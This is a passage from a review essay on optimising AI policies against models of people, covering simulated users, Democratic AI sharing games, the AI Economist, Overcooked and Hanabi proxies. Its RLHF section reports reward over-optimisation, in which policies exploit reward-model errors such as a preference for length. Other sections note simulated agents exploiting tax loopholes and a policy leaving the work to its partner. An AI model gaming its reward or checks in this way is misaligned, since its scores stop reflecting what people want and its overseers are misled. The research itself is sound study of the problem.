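A designer who deploys p*, collects new data, refits the human model and optimises again will get p* back. *Performative Prediction* (2020) defines this kind of stability for predictive models and notes that a stable solution need not be the best one. Suppose assistant A asks many questions, so its users learn to open with short requests, while assistant B answers at once, so its users learn to explain themselves fully. The scores below are invented.

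| Assistant | With users accustomed to A | With users accustomed to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 65 |
| B | 55 | 70 |

Both assistants are stable, because each does better than the other with its own users. B is the better choice, since in the long run it earns 70 and A earns 60. But a designer who starts with A and models its users accurately will conclude that B is worse. Retraining will never correct this mistake, because the model describes A's current users, and switching to B would change those users.

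With different numbers, each assistant could do best with the other's users, and retraining would switch back and forth forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes this cycle, in which each refit causes another shift, as a central problem of the field. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the definition of stability to mixtures of models, which covers cases where no single model is stable.

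People's adaptation to a policy shows up in the data when they act differently in the same situation under different policies, or when a policy's score drifts as they get used to it. A short trial with new participants can miss this because they still have the expectations they arrived with.

### The model leaves out something people do

A human model may be unable to represent some behaviour. If it can't represent people leaving, tiring or objecting, the simulation won't penalise the policy for actions that would cause these reactions in real people.

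Suppose an assistant may ask up to ten questions before it answers. After n questions, it solves the problem with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.7ⁿ, which is 50% with no questions and 99% with ten. If simulated users never leave, asking ten questions is the best policy. Now suppose that 10% of the remaining real users give up at each question. The success rate becomes 0.9ⁿ × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7ⁿ), which peaks at 61% with two questions and falls to 34% with ten. Optimising against the simulated users therefore raises the simulated success rate from 50% to 99% but lowers the real one from 50% to 34%. Accurate predictions of what the remaining users say would not reveal the problem. For this reason, Naous and colleagues include ending the conversation among the things a simulated user must learn.

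Real users often object to what an agent does. *PersonaForge* (2026) searched records of people working with AI agents for words that signal a correction, and found them in 38.7% of sessions with several user turns. The most common complaint was that the agent had lost track of earlier information. Training with a simulated user who never objects gives an agent no incentive to avoid such mistakes and no practice in recovering from them.

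Simulated students often don't make the mistakes that a tutor needs to correct. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) examined the points in recorded tutoring conversations where real students had made an error. Standard simulated students replied without error at 82–93% of these points. A tutor optimised with them could be rewarded for explanations that would leave a real student confused. The study's new system made errors more often, at 52% of these points in one dataset and 76% in another.

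Small differences between simulated and real users matter too. In the human conversations studied in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), 33.3% of users' turns only repeated information they had already given. An assistant that mistakes a repeated detail for a new request would not be penalised in a simulation where users say everything once. Some simulators also add behaviour that is less common in people. For most fine-tuned simulators, between 18.6% and 50.5% of turns did nothing to advance the task, compared with 6.9% for people.

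An omission can also make a policy look worse than it is. This may have happened in *Overcooked*, where the proxy human could not learn to avoid a rigid partner. Researchers can find omissions by listing what participants do in a trial and checking which of those actions never, or hardly ever, happen in simulation. An average prediction error can hide omissions, because a participant who leaves ends the conversation, but leaving counts as only one event among many.

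### One average person stands in for a varied population

A model can be right about the average person and still lead the designer to the wrong policy. *HACHIMI-II* divides the real students in one dataset into thirds by how often they answered correctly. The thirds averaged 34%, 58% and 81%. A simulated student who is right 58% of the time matches the middle third and the overall average, but few of the students in the other two thirds.

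Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lesson at a fixed level raises a student's test score by 10 points if the level suits the student and by 2 if it doesn't. A second lesson starts with a diagnostic test, which takes up time, and then adapts to the student. It raises every student's score by 8 points. If every simulated student is average, the fixed lesson suits them all and wins by 10 points to 8. In the real population it suits only the middle third, so its average gain is (10 + 2 + 2)/3, or about 4.7 points, and the adaptive lesson wins. The ranking reverses because the simulation treats all students as alike, so a policy tested in it gains nothing from finding out how they differ.

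The sign is that simulated scores vary less from person to person than real ones, as with Bean and colleagues' simulated patients. It can also be that the gap between simulated and real scores differs across groups, as it did for groups of Americans in Seshadri and colleagues' study.

The usual checks can easily miss the problem. Most methods for judging realism look only at individual dialogues, according to *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), so a simulator could pass with a thousand convincing conversations that all come from the same kind of user. In work on mental health chatbots, *DIAL* (2025) made simulated users more diverse by training them against a second network that tried to tell their conversations from real ones.

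### Reward models as models of a rater

The most detailed measurements of over-optimisation come from reward models. Developers of chat assistants ask people which of two replies they prefer, and train a reward model to give the preferred reply a higher score. They then use reinforcement learning to make the assistant's replies score well, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the reward model as trained to mimic human ratings, so it is a model of a human rater. It usually scores one finished reply, so its errors can't compound over a conversation, and the effects of selection and unfamiliar outputs are easier to see.

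In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) measured this effect using human judges. They trained a reward model on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then optimised a series of policies against it with progressively weaker penalties for departing from the original policy. People then compared the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, people's preference for them fell while the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The most heavily optimised summaries were long and poor, though they still gave the rough gist of the post.

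Length was probably one of the weak points. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger of two later reward models preferred the new version less than two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about 76% of the time.

In the same study, the larger reward model agreed with people on 69.7% of comparisons between summaries from a policy trained only on examples, and on 62.3% for an optimised policy. Agreement between people also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, so the drop in the model's agreement isn't clear evidence of distribution shift. The optimised summaries may have been harder to tell apart. A designer who tracks a human model's accuracy during optimisation should therefore also track how well people agree with one another.

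Human judgements were too expensive for measuring the whole curve precisely, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller reward models. They then optimised policies against the small models and scored the results with the gold one. One method was *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score followed

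R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log d in place of the second d. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 replies and correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data gave higher peaks.

Independent, normally distributed errors would make the gold score rise more slowly than the small model's score, but they would never make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of that data, but past some length they no longer are.

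*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a policy does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised policy gets better scores from the reward model even on new prompts, but the scores no longer reflect what people want. Holding out some prompts from training would therefore not reveal the problem.

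The pattern appears with more than one training method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-4 as the judge, found a similar curve for methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

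### What the newer studies add

Recent work has asked how much more human data would help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the limit on the KL divergence. Their theoretical model is close to the example of the 100 candidates. Replies have normally distributed true values, and the comparisons help the designer to pick a good one. The expected maximum of n normal values grows only as √log n, so each further improvement requires many times more data.

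They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In the main experiment, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. If the gain is proportional to √log M, the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. The formula also suggests that the limit on the KL divergence should grow with log M, since a lower limit wastes data and a higher one risks over-optimisation. As in Gao and colleagues' study, a large reward model took the place of people.

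New data can also come from the optimised policy itself. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting preferences, training a reward model and optimising a policy. Over-optimisation decreased with each round, and training the reward model on the data from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. A gold model again supplied the preferences and did not change between rounds, so the experiment could not include people whose standards change as they get used to better replies.

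Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, ask whether a designer can use human ratings to predict the gain before optimising. The correlation between the reward and human ratings is not enough, because it averages over all outputs, whereas optimisation concentrates on those with the highest rewards. Their formula for the gain at KL divergence K is A√K + BK. The coefficient A measures how closely the reward follows human ratings overall. B measures how that relationship bends as high-reward outputs become more common, and a negative B means that the gains begin to level off.

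They estimated both coefficients from 30% of the rated items in several datasets, mostly of summaries, translations and stories, and predicted the gain on the rest. The predictions had smaller errors with both coefficients than with A alone. In a test with actual training, scored by a reward model rather than people, the gain was about half of what the idealised calculation gave.

The predictions also cover only very slight optimisation, up to a KL divergence of 0.1. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the better of two replies already exceeds that limit, at 0.19. Of these studies, only Stiennon and colleagues' had people judge policies optimised past the peak.

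## Rules for sharing money, trained on virtual players and tested on real groups

Several teams have used simulations to optimise rules for sharing or taxing money, then tested the rules on new groups of people playing for real money. Some of the rules did at least as well with people as in simulation. One lost clearly to another rule that differed only in the human model used to train it.

### A sharing rule that learns to win votes

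*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), which describes the sharing game, calls the method *Democratic AI* because it optimises a rule to win votes. In each of the ten rounds, one of the four players receives ten coins and the other three each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, an amount that stays the same throughout the game. Players keep the coins they don't put into the common fund.

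The study compared the learned rule with three standard ones. Suppose the richest player contributes five of ten coins, while the other three players have four coins each and contribute them all. The 17 coins in the fund grow by 60% to 27.2, which the three standard rules divide as follows.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Richest player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (strict egalitarian) | Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 |
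| Libertarian | In proportion to the coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction of their coins that players contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Koster and colleagues observed a weakness in each rule in games with 756 people. Under equal shares, contributions fell from round to round, because players could profit from the fund without paying into it. The libertarian rule encouraged contributions but left players very unequal. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players soon learned to contribute, but the richest player didn't increase contributions when the others were much poorer. In the example, the richest player puts in five coins and gets back 3.9.

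The formula for the virtual players' votes used the best predictor of votes in pilot games, the *relative payout*, which is a player's payout divided by the coins that the player received at the start of the round. If R_A and R_B are a player's total relative payouts over ten rounds under rules A and B, the probability of voting for A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 · (R_A − R_B))).

For example, a player with four coins who gets 0.4 coins more per round under A has a difference of 1, and has about an 80% chance of voting for A. The researchers obtained similar rules with a wide range of values in place of 1.4.

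To find a strong rival for training, the researchers ran a simulated tournament between the standard rules and mixtures of them. The liberal egalitarian rule won, so they trained the new rule against it. The new rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one but returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. It uses only information from the current round. The researchers set this limit to make the rule easier to interpret, but it may also have made the rule less able to exploit errors in the virtual players.

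Koster and colleagues note that the rule could set payouts outside the human data, so the virtual players had to generalise. Their check on 384 held-out people was easier in one respect, because the network predicted each contribution from what real players had done so far. While the rule was being trained, the network had only the virtual players' earlier actions to predict from, so an early error could affect every later round.

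### Predicted votes and real votes

Among new players, the learned rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares and 60.8% against the libertarian rule, both wider margins than it had against the liberal egalitarian rule. Koster and colleagues' preprint also reports the virtual players' votes, so they can be compared with the real ones. Each cell below shows the learned rule's percentage of the virtual votes, then of the real votes. The last row averages the virtual figures and gives the published totals for the real votes.

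| Coins for each of the other three players | Against equal shares | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.5 / 56.8 | 60.6 / 62.2 | 51.3 / 43.5 |
| 4 | 61.7 / 70.3 | 54.6 / 66.7 | 51.0 / 51.8 |
| 6 | 64.4 / 62.8 | 53.0 / 58.3 | 51.6 / 58.2 |
| 8 | 64.2 / 68.8 | 52.3 / 57.5 | 51.5 / 51.1 |
| 10 | 67.5 / 70.7 | 52.1 / 59.9 | 51.9 / 64.5 |
| Overall | 63.7 / 66.2 | 54.5 / 60.8 | 51.5 / 54.5 |

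(The preprint's counts against the liberal egalitarian rule add up to 951 of 1,768 votes, or 53.8%, slightly below the published total.)

Overall, the rule did better with people than with the virtual players it had trained on, by 2.5, 6.3 and 3.0 points against the three rivals, so there is no sign that optimisation inflated its score. The results with virtual players also put the three rivals in the correct order of strength.

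The virtual players were much worse at predicting which groups would like the learned rule. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, it won between 51.0% and 51.9% of the virtual vote for every distribution of wealth, but its share of the real vote ranged from 43.5% to 64.5%. Some of this variation is noise, especially as votes from people in the same group are not independent. But when everyone has ten coins, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical, so the votes against each are two separate tests of the same comparison. The virtual players gave the learned rule about 52% both times, while people gave it 59.9% and 64.5%, so the virtual players probably do underestimate its popularity in equal groups.

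In the most unequal groups, the learned rule may have been less popular than the liberal egalitarian rule. It won 47.4% of the votes when Koster and colleagues combined the two most unequal distributions, and they report no reliable difference. Their one-tailed test looked only for evidence that the learned rule was more popular. A designer who cared mainly about very unequal groups would have no reason to replace the liberal egalitarian rule, although the simulation slightly favoured doing so.

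The voting formula may account for some of the errors. It assumed that relative payout predicts votes, and this held in real votes between the learned rule and every rival. But when the rival was the libertarian or liberal egalitarian rule, absolute payout mattered too, and people favoured the learned rule for reasons that neither payouts nor contributions explained. Leaving these influences out of the formula made the learned rule look worse in those two comparisons than it was.

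The virtual players were nevertheless accurate enough to justify optimising against them for much longer than a person could practise. The researchers trained 61 former players to divide the fund, telling them after each practice game how many virtual votes they had won. These referees then set the payouts for 244 new players, earning £2 per vote, and 62.4% of the players preferred the learned rule. The referees were less willing to give the richest player a low payout, and they gave poorer players too little for contributing generously. But the referees had played only a few practice games, so the result doesn't show that people would do worse with as much training as the program.

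### Replacing the imitations with rational players

To find out whether the human data mattered, Koster and colleagues trained another rule in the same way but with rational players in place of the virtual ones. The preprint explains how these players work. Each has a number g, called its generosity, which determines how many of its e coins it contributes:

c = e / (1 + exp(−g)).

After each round, the player calculates how a small change in g would affect its own return if everyone else's contribution stayed the same, then changes g in the direction that raises the return. Players vary at random in their initial generosity and learning speed. They vote by the same formula as the imitations, so the two rules differ only in the model of contributions used to train them.

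The rule trained on rational players gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. In real groups, the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less money for everyone, including the poorer players. Of 736 participants, 42.8% preferred this rule to the one trained on imitations of people.

The lost contributions may not be the whole explanation. If they were, this rule should have done worst where the richest player held the largest share of the coins, but it won 44.6% of the votes when the others had two coins each and 48.6% when they had four, compared with only 33.3% and 35.5% when they had six and eight. This may be partly because the rule trained on imitations was itself less popular in very unequal groups. When everyone had ten coins, the two rules were about equally popular, and Koster and colleagues suggest that rational players may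 be a good model of people in that case.

Simulated players that pursue their own reward have worked better elsewhere. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of the field by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), describes another rule for the same kind of game. Its simulated players adapted quickly to each version of the rule, while the rule changed slowly over many groups of players. The result transferred to new groups of people. How simulated players adapt may therefore matter as much as whether they learned from human data.

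### Taxes learned without human data

*The AI Economist* (2020) used reinforcement learning agents to design taxes. Simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. They learn to maximise the value of their income after tax, minus a penalty for their labour. A planner learns to set tax rates that maximise total income multiplied by a measure of equality. The researchers trained the workers and planner together because workers with fixed habits would not react to a new tax.

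Such agents have an advantage over imitations of people, because they look for loopholes that may not appear in past data. The simulated workers learned to pay less tax by alternating between high and low incomes from one tax period to the next. The planner still scored 16% higher than the best alternative, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. *The AI Economist*, the 2022 journal version by Zheng, Trott and colleagues, reports that in one-step economies the method finds the tax policy that theory shows to be optimal. That is good evidence that the optimiser works, but it doesn't show that people behave like the simulated workers.

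The results with people were mixed. In 51 games with 58 participants, the learned taxes scored significantly higher than no taxes on the original measure, but only about as high as the Saez formula and US federal rates. In another 60 games with 51 participants, the learned taxes did better than all three alternatives on a different measure, which gives more weight to poorer players' welfare.

The 16% advantage belonged to a planner that reset the tax rates ten times per game. The participants played with a fixed set of rates from other training runs, which was only competitive with the Saez formula in simulation too. The results therefore don't show that the advantage disappeared with people. The researchers also removed trading from the game because they could not find a usable interface for it, and divided the income thresholds by three because people earned less than the simulated workers.

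They also excluded 14 games with low total income, after finding signs that some participants had connection problems or were not taking part properly. Total income is part of the score, so this exclusion may have removed games in which a tax policy did badly.

Some people also blocked others from reaching resources or trapped them in corners, and *The AI Economist* attributes part of this to the lack of trading. The simulated workers had learned a strategy without blocking, so the planner could not learn how taxes affect such behaviour.

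### Updating the players as the rule changes

Tacchetti and colleagues describe learning from people as a paradox, because designers need a good model of people to find a good rule, but need people to play under that rule to get a good model. In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) object that Democratic AI builds its model of people "once and for all", as though their behaviour did not depend on the rule.

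The objection is somewhat overstated, because the pilot data included games under earlier versions of the learned rule, and the virtual players could respond to the payouts they received. But the pilot data did not include people's responses to the final rule.

Balaguer and colleagues therefore collected new data as the rule developed. They began with a random rule and ran seven rounds with a total of 1,656 people. In each round, groups played two games and voted for the one they preferred. Both games used the same rule, which the players didn't know, so only chance differences in how people played could make one game better than the other. They trained networks on all the data collected so far to predict contributions and votes. They then optimised the rule to win votes against a copy of itself and used the optimised rule with new groups.

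The researchers limited this optimisation to 2,000 updates in each round except the last, which had 10,000. More updates per round would have moved the rule further from anything that people had played, so the virtual players' responses would have relied more on guesswork. Fewer updates would have required more rounds of data collection. The limit keeps the rule close to the data, much as a KL divergence penalty does for a chat assistant.

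To see whether people's behaviour changed, Balaguer and colleagues tested each round's player models on the data from every round. Each model's predictions became progressively worse on data from later rounds. The researchers conclude that people behaved differently as the rule changed, the kind of effect that performative prediction describes.

The table is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares each model's error with that of the model from the same round as the data, which had trained on those data. Earlier models would therefore look worse even if people had not changed. The researchers also used larger networks from the fourth round onwards, which may have widened the difference. A steady decline still suggests that something changed, but it could be distribution shift rather than a change in how people reacted to the same situations.

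The researchers stopped after seven rounds because new versions were no longer winning many more votes than earlier ones in a simulated tournament. Virtual players cast those votes, so the final rule still needed a test with people. In that test, it won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, though this result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p < 0.06). It won at least half of the votes for every distribution of wealth.

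This is almost the same as the 54.5% for Democratic AI, which used roughly 4,000 sets of pilot data and trained against the rival it later faced. Repeated updating therefore appears to produce a similar rule with less data and less prior knowledge. The study does not show whether the updating itself helped, because it did not compare the final rule with one trained only once on data from the same number of people.

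### An accurate model with an incomplete objective

The closest match between virtual and real players comes from Koster, Pîslar and colleagues' *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), the published version of their study of a shared resource. The pool starts full, at 200 units. In each of 40 rounds, the rule hands out units to four players, who return as many as they like and keep the rest as profit. Returned units grow by 40% before re-entering the pool. If everyone keeps 29% of what they receive, the pool lasts indefinitely. The learned rule was trained to maximise the players' total profit.

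The simplest rules failed in different ways. Equal division let players keep everything at the others' expense, and the pool usually ran dry. Proportional division gave each player a share based on what they had returned in the last round, so anyone who returned nothing received no units and had none to return later. The pool survived in 60% of the proportional games, but never with all four players still active.

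Under the learned rule, it survived in 65% of games, and all four players were still active in 55% of those. Total profit was about 150% higher than under the proportional rule. The learned rule typically stopped giving units to players who returned nothing, then made them a generous offer after one to five rounds.

The virtual players predicted these results well. They were trained on 537 games, 234 of them played under early versions of the learned rule. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues chose them partly by how they behaved in simulation, selecting four networks that made high profits under the hand-written rules and low profits under a random rule. Each simulated group was drawn from these four.

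A harder test used a rule for which the virtual players had no data. After studying what the learned rule did, the researchers wrote a simpler one that mixes the equal and proportional divisions. If the pool contains R units, the weight on the equal division is

w = (R/200)²².

With a full pool, w is 1 and everyone gets the same. At 190 units w falls to 0.32, and at 180 to 0.10, so the division is mostly proportional unless the pool is nearly full. Simulations with the virtual players predicted that this rule would do about as well as the learned one. In 40 games under each rule, the two did not differ significantly in total profit, and both did better than the proportional rule.

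This is good evidence of generalisation, although the simpler rule combined ways of dividing the pool that resembled those in the virtual players' training data. That data included many fixed mixtures of equal and proportional division. The predictions also held even though the participants in this test, unlike the people in the training data, had read a description of the rule they played under.

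People can also improve with experience. In a further experiment, groups played three games in a row. Profits rose from the first game to the third in groups under a later version of the learned rule, but fell in groups under the proportional rule. The virtual players had learned from people who played only one game, so their training data did not show this effect.

The researchers trained that later version after adding new games to the data, which brought the total to 990. In 80 games under each rule, it produced more profit than the simpler rule but divided it less equally, roughly as simulations with the virtual players had predicted. Yet people preferred the simpler rule. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again.

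A more accurate model of how people play would not have prevented this. The virtual players predicted profit well, and the same rule earned more in simulation and with real groups, so there was no rank reversal. In the earlier notation, J_M and J_H were close, but J measured only total profit. The simulation did not include players' opinions of the rule, so training did not penalise a rule that people found unfair or confusing.

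It isn't clear why people preferred the simpler rule. Each group played under only one rule and rated it in a questionnaire, so nobody chose between the two directly. People under the simpler rule also read how it divided the units, while people under the learned rule read only that it aimed to make all players as much money as possible. They may have disliked its greater inequality, the lack of explanation, or both. A vote by groups that had played under both rules, with equally detailed explanations of each, would provide better evidence.

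The tax experiment had a similar problem. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that voters and governments would be unlikely to accept the planner's marginal rates, which were above 50% at every income level and up to 80% for people on lower incomes. The planner's objective included equality and total income but not political support.

Democratic AI avoids some of this by optimising for votes, which can reflect anything people care about. But the designer then needs a model of how people vote, and the model used in the sharing game missed some of their reasons for voting as they did. A majority vote may also be the wrong objective. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that it could favour a majority at the expense of a minority, and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective.

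## AI partners for cooperative games

In the money games, the policy set the payouts and people played. A policy can also play with a person for a shared score, and a wrong model of that person can then do much more harm. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games in which a program chooses left or right, and then a person also chooses left or right.

The first game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever the program wins, the person loses. A program that assumes perfect play goes right, where it is sure of at least 3 points and gets 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the second game, both players receive the same score. The program goes left because the best outcome there is worth 8 points, but reaching it depends on the person's choice. If the person chooses wrongly, both get 1 point, the worst outcome in the game.

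The same reasoning holds in larger two-player games. Let J_M(p) be the policy's score when the other player is perfect. In a zero-sum game, a policy that prepares for the strongest possible opponent scores at least J_M(p) against anyone, so its gap is zero or negative. In a cooperative game, perfect play on both sides gives the highest possible score. A real partner can only match or lower that score, so the gap is zero or positive. This helps explain why programs that practised against copies of themselves could beat experts at Go, while similar training can produce poor teammates. The zero-sum guarantee covers only policies that prepare for the strongest opponent, so a policy tuned to beat a particular model of a weak opponent may still lose to a real opponent.

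### The *Overcooked* experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested this argument in *Overcooked*. In the game, two cooks fill a pot with three onions, wait for the soup to cook and carry it on a dish to a serving counter, which earns the pair 20 points. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that more than 700 papers have since used the game to study coordination with unfamiliar partners.

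Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens. They discarded incomplete games and those in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have scored alone, which left 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They built the two clones from these games, one to train policies with and the other to serve as the proxy human. The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three time steps in the same place.

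They then trained one policy with copies of itself, one in a population of three networks that practised together, and one with the training clone. They also tried the clone itself as a partner. As an upper reference point, they trained a policy with the proxy human, the same partner it would meet in the test.

The self-play and population policies scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the proxy human they struggled to match even the plain clone. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play policy used only the top one. When its partner filled the other pot, it waited indefinitely for soup from the top one. The clone-trained policy used both pots and scored higher overall, but it scored lower than the policy trained with the proxy human because it had practised with a slightly wrong model.

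In the test with people, 60 participants each played in all five kitchens with one kind of policy. The clone-trained policy scored significantly higher on average than the self-play and population policies. It scored higher than both in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the two in the other kitchens.

This result depends on which games are counted. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, some because they were incomplete and others because the participant had mostly watched the partner or got in its way, apparently to see how it would react. With these games included, the lead over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The researchers had also dropped the weakest pairs from the training data, so their evidence was mainly about competent people who were trying to cooperate.

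The size of the gap between simulated and human results is also uncertain, because the two sets of scores come from slightly different policies. After the study with people, the researchers improved the training settings and updated the simulated results, but did not repeat the study.

### How the clone failed

For two of the kitchens, Carroll and colleagues also built planners, which search ahead for the best sequence of actions and use a human model to predict the partner's moves. A planner worked well with the proxy human when it used the proxy human as its model, but when it used the training clone instead, it often got stuck and earned little or no reward. To keep the search manageable, the researchers had made the planner and the human models deterministic, so each always did the same thing in the same situation. If a wrong prediction brought the pair back to an earlier position, they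 could repeat the same moves until the end of the game.

The clone-trained policy faced the same mismatch between the two clones and still did well. It was trained with a clone that chose its actions partly at random, which probably exposed it to many positions that a perfect prediction would have avoided. The harm from an error in the human model therefore depends on both the size of the error and how the designer uses the model.

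The quality of the clones also mattered. Clones paired with copies of themselves did much worse in two kitchens than in the others, where most of them scored about as well as an average person. In one of the two, a barrier separates the players and neither can serve a soup alone. In the other, the best strategy is to pass onions across a counter. The clone-trained policy also did not perform as well with real players in these kitchens, and Carroll and colleagues attribute this to the poor clones. A designer could have noticed the problem before recruiting people to play with the policy, by comparing pairs of clones with the recorded pairs of people.

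If the clone is competent, a policy can do well in training by letting the clone do the work, because the two players share the reward. This happened in most kitchens when the researchers trained policies with good clones from the start, so they instead began with self-play and switched to the clone gradually. Even so, in one role in one kitchen, the finished policy left most of the hard work to its partner.

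The clones also couldn't learn during a game, so the policy trained with them had no chance to learn how to benefit from a partner who adapts. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this limitation may have exaggerated the policy's lead over self-play in simulation.

Separate evidence suggests that people adapt to an AI partner, but it doesn't show that this raises the score. In an *Overcooked* study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people gradually took over more of the deliveries from their AI partner, while the team's performance stayed about the same. The lead may also have shrunk because the training clone was more like the proxy human than like real players, which probably inflated the clone-trained policy's simulated score. Comparing the early and late parts of each game with people would help to separate this explanation from adaptation.

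Carroll and colleagues warn that a human model trained by imitation is "prone to distributional shift that reinforcement learning will exploit". They suggest building in assumptions about how people reason, or regularly retraining the model on games between people and the current policy. Another option is to train the policy with a varied population of partners, as Zhang and colleagues did without human data. Their policy ranked first among those tested, both with imitation models of Carroll and colleagues' players and with 73 people, but they did not compare it with a policy trained on such models.

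### Proxy humans for Hanabi

A larger project has tried to build proxy humans that are good enough to replace people in routine tests. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses the card game *Hanabi*, in which players build five stacks of cards in order. They can see everyone's cards but their own, and can give each other only a limited number of hints. A perfect score is 25, but a third mistake ends the game with a score of zero. Experienced players follow conventions that give a hint more meaning than its literal content, so a partner who doesn't know the conventions can easily play the wrong card.

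The researchers had 147,621 games from a website whose players follow a shared set of conventions. They first trained clones with a memory of earlier moves. They then continued training them by reinforcement learning in self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original clone. The quantity to minimise was

(1 − λ) · L + λ · KL(clone ‖ proxy),

where L is the usual loss for reinforcement learning and the second term is the KL divergence. The penalty is large when the proxy gives a low probability to something the clone would often do. The final proxies used values of λ from 0.1 to 0.3.

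The table shows why the second stage was necessary. The researchers built two proxies for each number of players. The scores are for teams of copies of one model.

| | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people in the data | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| Average score of clones | 19.0 and 19.6 | 5.2 and 7.3 |
| Average score of proxies | 22.6 and 23.0 | 20.9 and 21.2 |
| Clones' games scoring zero | 11% and 18% | 66% and 76% |
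| Proxies' games scoring zero | 0.1% or less | 0.2% and 0.3% |
| People's moves predicted correctly by clones | 67% | 51% |
| People's moves predicted correctly by proxies | 63% | 44% |

The clones were better than the proxies at predicting people's moves but much worse at playing. A clone can usually choose the most likely human move and still lose the game by making three errors, especially if an early error leads to a position that is rare in the data.

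In a further experiment with two players, the share of human moves that the model predicted fell from 67% to 33% without the penalty. The model never scored zero with copies of itself, but it played badly with the original clone because it had learned conventions that the clone did not share. With λ at 0.7, the model still predicted 67% of moves, but 2.3% of its games scored zero. With λ at 0.2, it predicted 63% and had no zero scores in 5,000 games.

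### Are the proxies human enough?

Dizdarević and colleagues checked the proxies in three ways. They measured how well the proxies predicted moves in held-out games. They paired the proxies with plain clones, and the clones scored higher with the proxies than with copies of themselves. They also compared the proxies with the human data on how much players knew about the cards they played and how often they gave a hint when they could. The proxies gave hints on 45–48% of the turns when they could, compared with 47% for people in two-player games and 49% in three-player games.

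These checks make it likely that the proxies kept the conventions, but they are weaker evidence about how people respond to an unfamiliar partner. The proxies began as clones, so we would expect them to work well with clones, and very different players can have the same average habits. The recordings also include no games that scored zero, so they can't show how often real teams lose. The proxies' low failure rate came from reinforcement learning, and real players may be less reliable when a partner does something odd. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet had people play with the proxies, which they acknowledge would be the "ultimate validation".

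The challenge makes it hard to optimise a policy against the proxies. The researchers keep the proxies on their own server, and entrants must register their experiment in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games. Entrants can train on a small public set of human games.

The first results suggest that even a very bad clone can be a useful training partner. With two players, a clone trained on 1,000 games averaged 2.1 points with the proxies, but a policy trained against such a clone, by Carroll and colleagues' method, averaged 19.4, compared with 10.2 for ordinary self-play. Training against a clone of the full dataset raised the policy's score to 22.6. With three players, policies trained against clones scored 11.9 with the small dataset and 18.8 with the full one. Some of the improvement from using the full dataset may come from the clones' resemblance to the proxies, which had started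 as clones of the same data.

The best two-player entry within the data limit used no human data. It scored 21.0 with *off-belief learning*, which stops policies from developing arbitrary conventions in self-play. A later test casts doubt on whether such a score indicates how well a policy plays with people. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) paired several policies with the proxies and with the Will-Hanabi bot, a hand-written program that follows a basic version of the same conventions.

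| Policy | Score with the learned proxies | Score with the hand-written bot |
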